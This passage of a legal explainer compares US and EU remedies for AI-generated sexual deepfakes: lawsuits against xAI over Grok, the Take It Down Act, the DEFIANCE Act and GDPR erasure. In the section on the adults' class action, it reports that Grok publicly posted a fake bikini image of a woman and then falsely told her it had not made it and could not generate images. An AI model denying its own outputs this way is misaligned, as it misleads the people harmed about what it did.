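St. Clair also failed to get an emergency order. Within days of her complaint, the New York judge denied her requests, though he told xAI to explain why he should not grant an injunction later (Mealey's' *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026)). By July a judge had ordered the case moved to Texas. St. Clair asked an appeals court to intervene, but the judge refused to delay the move in the meantime because she had not shown she was likely to succeed (Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual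 Images* (2026)). In Amsterdam, by contrast, Offlimits obtained its order against Grok one month after serving its summons.

### The adults' class action

A woman in South Carolina filed a proposed class action against xAI in federal court in San José on 23 January. According to her *Class Action Complaint* (2026), she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January. The next morning she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, with no sign that it was fake. X at first refused to take it down. She reported it several times a day until X removed it on the third day, by which time more than 100 people had seen it. When she complained to Grok, it replied that it had not made the picture and could not generate images. She lost about five hours of unpaid work.

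Her claims include appropriation, violation of section 3344, defamation, negligence, public nuisance and product liability. The statutes on intimate images would be of little use to her because the picture shows no nudity.

The plaintiff's lawyers argue that her claim meets the commercial requirement of section 3344 because Grok's ability to undress people in images helps xAI sell subscriptions. Their best evidence is that in January 2026 Grok began answering requests for such images with a link to buy a subscription. But that shows xAI sold the feature, and a court may require proof that xAI used the plaintiff's likeness to sell it. If she wins, the minimum damages of $750 may exceed her lost wages. For 100,000 women the minimum would total $75 million, although her complaint estimates only that the class has "hundreds" of members.

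Her product liability claim concerns how xAI designed Grok, so it avoids the question of whether the company "published" anything. The complaint lists safeguards that other companies use, such as removing sexual material from training data, filtering requests and checking each finished image before showing it. It also quotes a published instruction that Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless told otherwise. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a similar claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI and was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. However, product liability traditionally compensates physical injury or property damage, and the plaintiff suing xAI alleges distress and lost time.

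The suit now has four plaintiffs, including a man from New Jersey who had posted a shirtless photograph. Another plaintiff, who is not alleged to use X, learned in February that police had arrested her father on charges involving child sexual abuse material. She alleges that he used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor (KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*).

xAI asked Judge Casey Pitts to pause the case during related criminal proceedings or move it to Texas. It said that the three X users had clicked "Got it" on a notice about the new terms. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens. Judge Pitts refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He had already let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, as Kim (2026),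 in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reports.

In August, another judge in the same district refused to send a separate privacy case to Texas because Grok's sign-up screen had not made the terms conspicuous enough (PPC Land). But three judges in the district have enforced X's forum-selection clause. A depicted person who never joined X has an advantage because she has not agreed to any terms.

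Even without the dispute over Texas, the plaintiffs would find it hard to represent everyone Grok has shown undressed in images. Many of those people do not know that the images exist, and xAI can argue that each case raises a separate question of consent.

### Suits over children's photographs

Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in the same court on 16 March. They say someone made sexual images and videos of them with a separate app that ran on xAI's model (Huo, 2026, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that xAI licensed its technology to app companies, often abroad, to "outsource the liability". If a court accepts that theory, people could sue a model's supplier when the app's operator is out of reach.

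The sums at stake are much larger than in the adults' case. The girls rely on Masha's Law, which lets victims of federal child pornography offences claim at least $150,000 each, so the minimum for 1,000 victims would be $150 million. The girls in *Doe v. Boland* won their money under the same law. Federal law expressly covers images altered to show an identifiable minor in sexually explicit conduct.

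Their 13 counts also include one for profiting from sex trafficking, one of the few civil claims for which Congress has limited Section 230. The girls would still have to show that xAI's own conduct amounted to trafficking, which seems difficult. Their stronger answer to Section 230 is that xAI's model produced the images, so xAI was not hosting someone else's content.

In July two more plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, joined the suit, which expanded to include Stability AI, another maker of image models. The new plaintiffs also allege that xAI gave the authorities too little information about a suspected offender, according to Michigan Public (2026). Another proposed class action claims that xAI further trained Grok on abusive images that Grok had generated (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

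In the same month xAI sued one of its users, a South Carolina man, for allegedly making child sexual abuse material with Grok. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it the first case of its kind. The lawsuit supports xAI's claim that users are to blame, but a court can hold both the user and the company responsible for the same image.

No court is known to have ruled on whether xAI is liable in any of these private suits. The decisions so far concern location, secrecy and timing.

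### States and cities

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X Corp. and the former xAI companies on 23 November 2026. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February, so a court could hold a much larger company liable than the one that launched Grok.

Both states rely on consumer protection law and allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. This is a sensible way around Section 230 because a company's promises about its own product are its own words. Oregon also claims that releasing Grok without good enough protections was itself a violation of the state's trade practices law. The companies say they prohibit explicit images of real people without consent and that users deliberately got around the safeguards (Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

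Virginia can claim up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000. Oregon is asking the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic as a violation, not each image. 100 such violations would bring at most $2.5 million in penalties, so an order to change Grok may matter more. Virginia also seeks restitution for consumers, but a woman who never used X or Grok may not count as a consumer.

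California's attorney general is also investigating Grok. San Francisco has sued 16 nudification websites under California's Unfair Competition Law.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would settle the doubt about 15 U.S.C. 6851 by adding "digital forgeries" to it, meaning realistic intimate images of identifiable people made or altered with software, including AI. A depicted person could sue those who disclose such an image, or who make or possess one with intent to disclose it. She could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual damages and the defendant's profits.

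The Senate passed the bill in 2024, but the House did not act on it. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, during the Grok scandal. As of early December, the House does not appear to have passed it, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The Act would help Anna much more against Tom than against xAI. It would apply only to defendants who knew or recklessly disregarded that the depicted person had not consented, and a company could say that it knew nothing about any particular image. The bill also leaves Section 230 in place and doesn't cover bikini pictures.

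### How American law compares with the GDPR

| | GDPR | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any information about an identifiable living person, including a fake bikini picture | Varies by law: face scans, commercial use of a likeness, nudity or sexual acts |
| Who may sue | The depicted person, or in some cases a non-profit for her | The depicted person under some laws, only public officials under others; class actions are possible |
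| Proof of harm | She must prove damage, but it need not be serious | None for the fixed sums under Illinois or federal law; required for most torts |
| Sums available | Full compensation, with no fixed amount and no punitive damages | $750 for publicity rights, $1,000 or $5,000 in Illinois, $150,000 under the federal law; punitive damages under some laws |
| Platforms | The hosting exemption does not excuse breaches of GDPR duties | Section 230 blocks most claims over users' posts; AI output is undecided |

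The European rules would help a woman in the South Carolina plaintiff's position. Her bikini picture would be personal data, and she would not have to show that X had made money from her face or that anyone believed the image. She could also complain to a data protection authority for free.

American law offers more to a victim when the fake nude is realistic, the offender is known and a statute covers fakes. In 2023 a Texas jury awarded a woman $1.2 billion over genuine intimate images that her former boyfriend had posted, although she is unlikely to collect more than a fraction. Each side usually pays its own lawyers, and many lawyers work for a share of the award, so a claimant may be able to sue xAI without risking her savings. But few lawyers will take such a case for a share of a $750 award unless they can bring it for thousands of people at once.

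## United States: the Take It Down Act and removal within 48 hours

A depicted person who sues in the United States may wait years for compensation, and the picture can stay online in the meantime. Since 19 May 2026, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has required online platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act also made publishing such images without consent a federal crime from 19 May 2025, when the president signed it.

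### What the crime covers

The offence applies to genuine pictures and to "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate picture of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with software, including AI, and that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a genuine one. "Intimate" has the same meaning as in the 2022 federal civil statute. The picture must therefore show nudity or explicit sexual conduct, so the Act does not cover Grok's bikini pictures.

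If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published the forgery online without her consent. They must also prove that he meant to harm her or that the publication did harm her. Psychological, financial or reputational harm is enough. The Act does not apply if what the picture shows is a matter of public concern or something she voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting.

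For a genuine picture, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy. For a forgery, they must instead show a lack of consent, which makes forgeries easier to prosecute. But a forgery must also look realistic, so a defendant who prints "FAKE" across the picture can argue that no reasonable viewer would take it for a photograph.

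If the person shown is under 18, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. They don't have to prove harm or lack of consent. A boy who posts a fake nude of a classmate might say that he meant it as a joke, but such jokes are usually meant to humiliate. The offence excludes child pornography, which other federal laws punish much more heavily, so it mainly adds protection against nude pictures that don't meet the legal definition of child pornography.

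The maximum sentence is two years if the picture shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 18 months if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a minor. The court must order a convicted publisher to pay restitution, which can cover a victim's therapy and lost income. The Act does not expressly provide for any other payment to the person depicted.

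A user who makes a synthetic intimate image and keeps it commits no offence under the Act. The Act does not define "publish", so it is less clear whether sending the image to one friend is an offence.

The Act also exempts anyone who publishes a forgery "of himself or herself" nude or having sex. Congress presumably wanted to protect people who post their own pictures, but the literal wording also covers a man who publishes a fake video of himself having sex with a colleague. A court might reject that reading, but judges usually interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

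### What a platform must do

The depicted person, or someone she authorises, sends the platform a written request. It must contain:

- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information for the platform to find the picture;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant details;
- contact details.

She doesn't have to prove who made the picture, that it harmed her or that publishing it was a crime. She doesn't need an account with the platform either, according to the *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, which the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent to large companies before the deadline.

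The platform has 48 hours to remove the picture and make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". The Act does not specify how hard a platform must look. The duty to look for copies would mean little if "known" covered only those that someone had reported, though a company could argue for that reading. The FTC tells platforms to find duplicates themselves. Even on the FTC's reading, a copy that has been cropped or had a new caption printed on it is not identical.

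The removal duty is broader than the crime in that it has no exception for matters of public concern or for people who chose to be naked in public. A woman who protested topless could demand that a social network remove a news photograph of her that a user had posted without her consent, even though no prosecutor could charge that user.

The duty applies to "covered platforms", which are public websites, apps and online services that either mainly provide a forum for users' content or regularly publish or host intimate images without consent as part of their business.

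| Service | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Social network or public image board | Yes |
| Website that regularly publishes non-consensual nudes its owner has chosen | Yes |
| Messaging app | Yes, according to the FTC |
| Email or broadband provider | No |
| News or streaming site with a comment section | Normally not |
| Nudification tool that shows the picture only to its user | Doubtful |

The Act partly supports the FTC's inclusion of messaging apps, because it lists "messages" among the kinds of user content. But the removal duty covers pictures "published on" a platform, and a company could argue that a private message to one person is not published. The depicted person would also have to learn of the message and tell the company where to find it. That would be easier with a group chat of sixty students, because one of them could show her the picture.

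### Prosecutions and seized domains

In April 2026 James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*, he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He sent AI-made sexual videos of one woman to her co-workers and demanded nude photographs from his victims' mothers.

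*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a court sentenced him to 15 years in September. The sentence is a poor guide to penalties under the Act, which has a maximum of two or three years per offence and was in force for only the last few weeks of his campaign. Most of the punishment must therefore relate to the other crimes.

A case in Brooklyn is a better test because prosecutors have announced charges only under the Act. In May 2026 they charged two men with posting thousands of fakes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. One man allegedly published at least 360 albums of about 90 women, and the albums drew millions of views. The other allegedly published about 113 albums of about 50 women, some of whom were not public figures. Each man faces up to two years in prison,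 and no verdict is publicly known.

Prosecutors have also used the Act to take websites offline. In June 2026 a federal judge issued a warrant to seize CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which carried hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls this the first domain seizure under the Act. Italian police had told U.S. authorities about the website, and U.S. authorities passed evidence to France, where police arrested someone in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

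European data protection authorities have had no comparable success with ClothOff. An American company manages all .com addresses, so a US warrant can disable one wherever its operator lives. The judge needed only probable cause to believe that someone was using the domains to commit a crime, and did not have to determine who owned them. But the operator of a seized website can reopen it under another country's domain, and the arrest in Nice probably did more than the seizure to prevent that.

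Prosecutors can seize website domains without relying on the Take It Down Act. In September 2026, New York prosecutors seized the domains of 12 websites that had shown fake sexual images of 1,200 people (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). A month later, federal prosecutors seized two domains that sold hacked nude pictures, in another joint operation with France. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026), does not mention the Act.

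The offenders in these cases published on a large scale or terrorised their victims. Federal prosecutors are much less certain to charge a student who posted one fake nude in a class chat, and they rarely charge minors with any crime.

### The FTC's enforcement so far

Only the FTC can enforce the removal duty. The Act gives a depicted person no right to sue a platform that ignores her request, and Section 230 would block most other claims she might bring against it over a user's post.

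Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088. A platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could owe the government about $53 million if a court counted each request as one violation. Under its general powers, the FTC can also ask a court to order compensation for people injured by such violations, but it has not said whether it would do so in these cases.

The agency began by sending letters in May 2026 to remind 15 companies of the deadline, including Meta, TikTok, X, Reddit, Discord and Snapchat, and it opened a complaints website on the day the duty took effect (FTC (2026)). A court can impose these penalties only on a company that knew, or should have known, that the law forbade its conduct, and a company that received a letter would find that hard to deny.

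On 20 May the FTC warned 12 nudification websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The agency published a template of the letter without the recipients' names. The FTC (2026) wrote that it had "reason to believe" each website was a covered platform, but that this was not a formal finding. It gave each operator 48 hours to contact the agency.

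Its legal theory is plausible for websites that display users' results in a public gallery. It is weaker for a tool that returns each picture only to the person who ordered it, because such a tool isn't a forum. The FTC could argue that the tool still regularly "hosts" or "makes available" non-consensual images. In the Spanish tests of ClothOff, a finished nude stayed at its own web address for at least a day, which would support that argument.

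Winning this argument would achieve little, because a nudification website could comply by adding a removal form and continue to generate fake nude images. Few of the women pictured would know to use the form. Minnesota's ban, now on hold, targets the tools themselves. Masnick (2026), the editor of Techdirt, considers it "ridiculously overbroad".

The FTC (2026) said in May that it was investigating violations. In September, its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained to the public how to complain. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have announced a case against any platform under the Act. Six months is not long for an investigation of a large company, but a small website with no removal form should be an easy first case.

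Nobody outside the companies and the FTC seems to know how well the 48-hour removal duty works. The FTC has not published the number of complaints it has received, and the Act doesn't require platforms to report how many requests they get, how many they grant or how long they take. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, from NCOSE, a campaign group that supports the law, lists letters and a conviction as signs of progress, but neither measures how quickly platforms remove images.

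### False requests and over-removal

The digital rights group EFF and more than 20 other organisations object to how Congress drafted the Act, according to All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19*. Most of the criticism concerns the Act's removal duty rather than the criminal offence it creates.

Critics fear that people will use false requests to remove lawful material. American copyright law has a similar notice system, but it lets the person who posted the material send a counter-notice to have it restored. It also makes anyone who knowingly sends a false notice liable for damages. The Take It Down Act has neither safeguard, and it doesn't require the platform to tell the user why a post was removed. Adult performers are especially at risk, because their work is sexual and a stranger could report it while pretending to be them.

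A platform also has little reason to resist a doubtful request. The Act protects it from lawsuits over anything it removes in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 5% chance that a request is genuine. If the FTC punished every mistake, leaving the picture up would cost the company about $2,650 on average. If the FTC punished one mistake in a thousand, it would still cost $2.65 on average, which is probably more than the company earns from one user's post.

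Supporters of the Act can point to limits in its text. The FTC can act only if a platform fails to "reasonably comply", so a platform that carefully examines a request and rejects it for good reason has a defence. The Act protects platforms from liability for wrongful removals only where the facts make unlawful publication "apparent", so a platform that deletes everything without looking might lose that protection. The duty also covers only intimate images, which many large platforms already restrict.

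The best reply to the Act's critics is that voluntary systems had served victims badly. In a 2024 experiment, Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nudes of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright infringements and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others within three weeks. The sample was small and covered one network, but the result suggests that X responded to a legal duty and not to its own rules.

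There is no good evidence yet of how often platforms have removed lawful pictures since May. Congress could have reduced this risk with little harm to victims, for example by requiring platforms to notify the user after taking a picture down and to consider any reply. It could also have penalised requests that the sender knew to be false.

### Selective enforcement and encryption

Some critics worry about who controls the FTC. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that he would use the bill for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The same month he dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners. A platform that the administration dislikes might therefore face penalties for delays that the FTC overlooks at other platforms, and it might remove satire of the president to avoid them.

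The Act gives the president little legal help against ordinary satire, since it covers only nudity and explicit sex. The FTC also sent its reminder to X, whose owner has been close to him, as well as to X's competitors. But sending a reminder takes little effort, and no one can judge whether the FTC enforces the Act even-handedly until it has brought some cases.

On an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and recipients can read a message, so the company can't search for copies of a reported picture. The Act doesn't exempt these services, and critics fear that companies will weaken their encryption, or scan pictures on people's phones, to avoid penalties.

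A company that runs an encrypted messaging service has a reasonable defence, because it only has to make "reasonable" efforts to remove "known" copies, and encryption prevents it from seeing copies that nobody has reported. If a member of a chat reports the picture, the company may be able to delete that message or close the sender's account without breaking encryption. The FTC could settle much of the uncertainty by saying that it won't require more than this. Its guidance for businesses lists messaging among the covered services but doesn't mention encryption.

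That guidance encourages platforms to use digital fingerprints, or hashes, to block new uploads of a removed picture. It also suggests sharing the hashes through StopNCII.org, a service for adults, or a similar service for minors, so that other platforms can block the picture. These measures would help a depicted person more than repeated removal requests, but they are voluntary.

### One image, two requests

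Suppose Anna, the student in the EU, finds Tom's realistic nude of her on a large American social network that has an Irish subsidiary. At 9 a.m. on Monday 2 November 2026, she sends the network a removal request under the Take It Down Act and an erasure request under the GDPR. The Act does not restrict removal requests to people in the United States, although the FTC may give a complaint from abroad lower priority.

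| | Take It Down Act | GDPR erasure request |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 9 a.m. on Wednesday 4 November | Erasure "without undue delay"; an answer by 2 December, or 2 February 2027 if the case is complicated |
| Who can receive it | A covered platform | Any controller, including the network, the tool's operator and a user outside the household exemption |
| What she must show | The location of the picture and a signed statement that she believes it is not consensual | That the picture is her personal data and that a ground for erasure applies, such as unlawful processing |
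| Grounds for refusal | The request is invalid or the picture is not intimate | Several, including freedom of expression |
| Copies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies on the same platform | Reasonable steps to inform other controllers if the network made the picture public |
| If the network does nothing | She can report it to the FTC | She can complain to an authority or sue, and claim compensation |

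A request under the Take It Down Act is better for getting this picture off this network quickly, because the deadline is exact to the hour and Anna doesn't have to argue about whether the network is a controller. Under the GDPR, leaving an obvious fake nude online until Wednesday could already be an undue delay, but a company that wants to dispute that has a month before it must reply.

If the network ignores both requests, the GDPR gives her more control than the Take It Down Act does. The FTC can seek a penalty, but only the network can delete the picture, according to Military Consumer, a US government advice site. She can't force the FTC to take up her complaint. In Europe she can ask a court to order erasure, or sue a data protection authority that ignores her complaint. Either route may take much longer than the picture takes to spread.

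Suppose the network removes the picture on Tuesday and Ben uploads a cropped copy on Thursday. The copy isn't identical and wasn't there when Anna complained, so she would have to send a new request under the Take It Down Act, and the network would have another 48 hours to remove it. Under the GDPR, she could argue that the network should have looked for the copy without being asked. Renate Künast is making much the same argument against Meta, and the CJEU has not yet ruled on it.

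Neither request to the network removes copies from other websites, so in practice she would have to find and contact each website herself. If Tom had asked for a picture of her in a bikini, the network could lawfully have ignored her request under the Take It Down Act, leaving her with only the GDPR.
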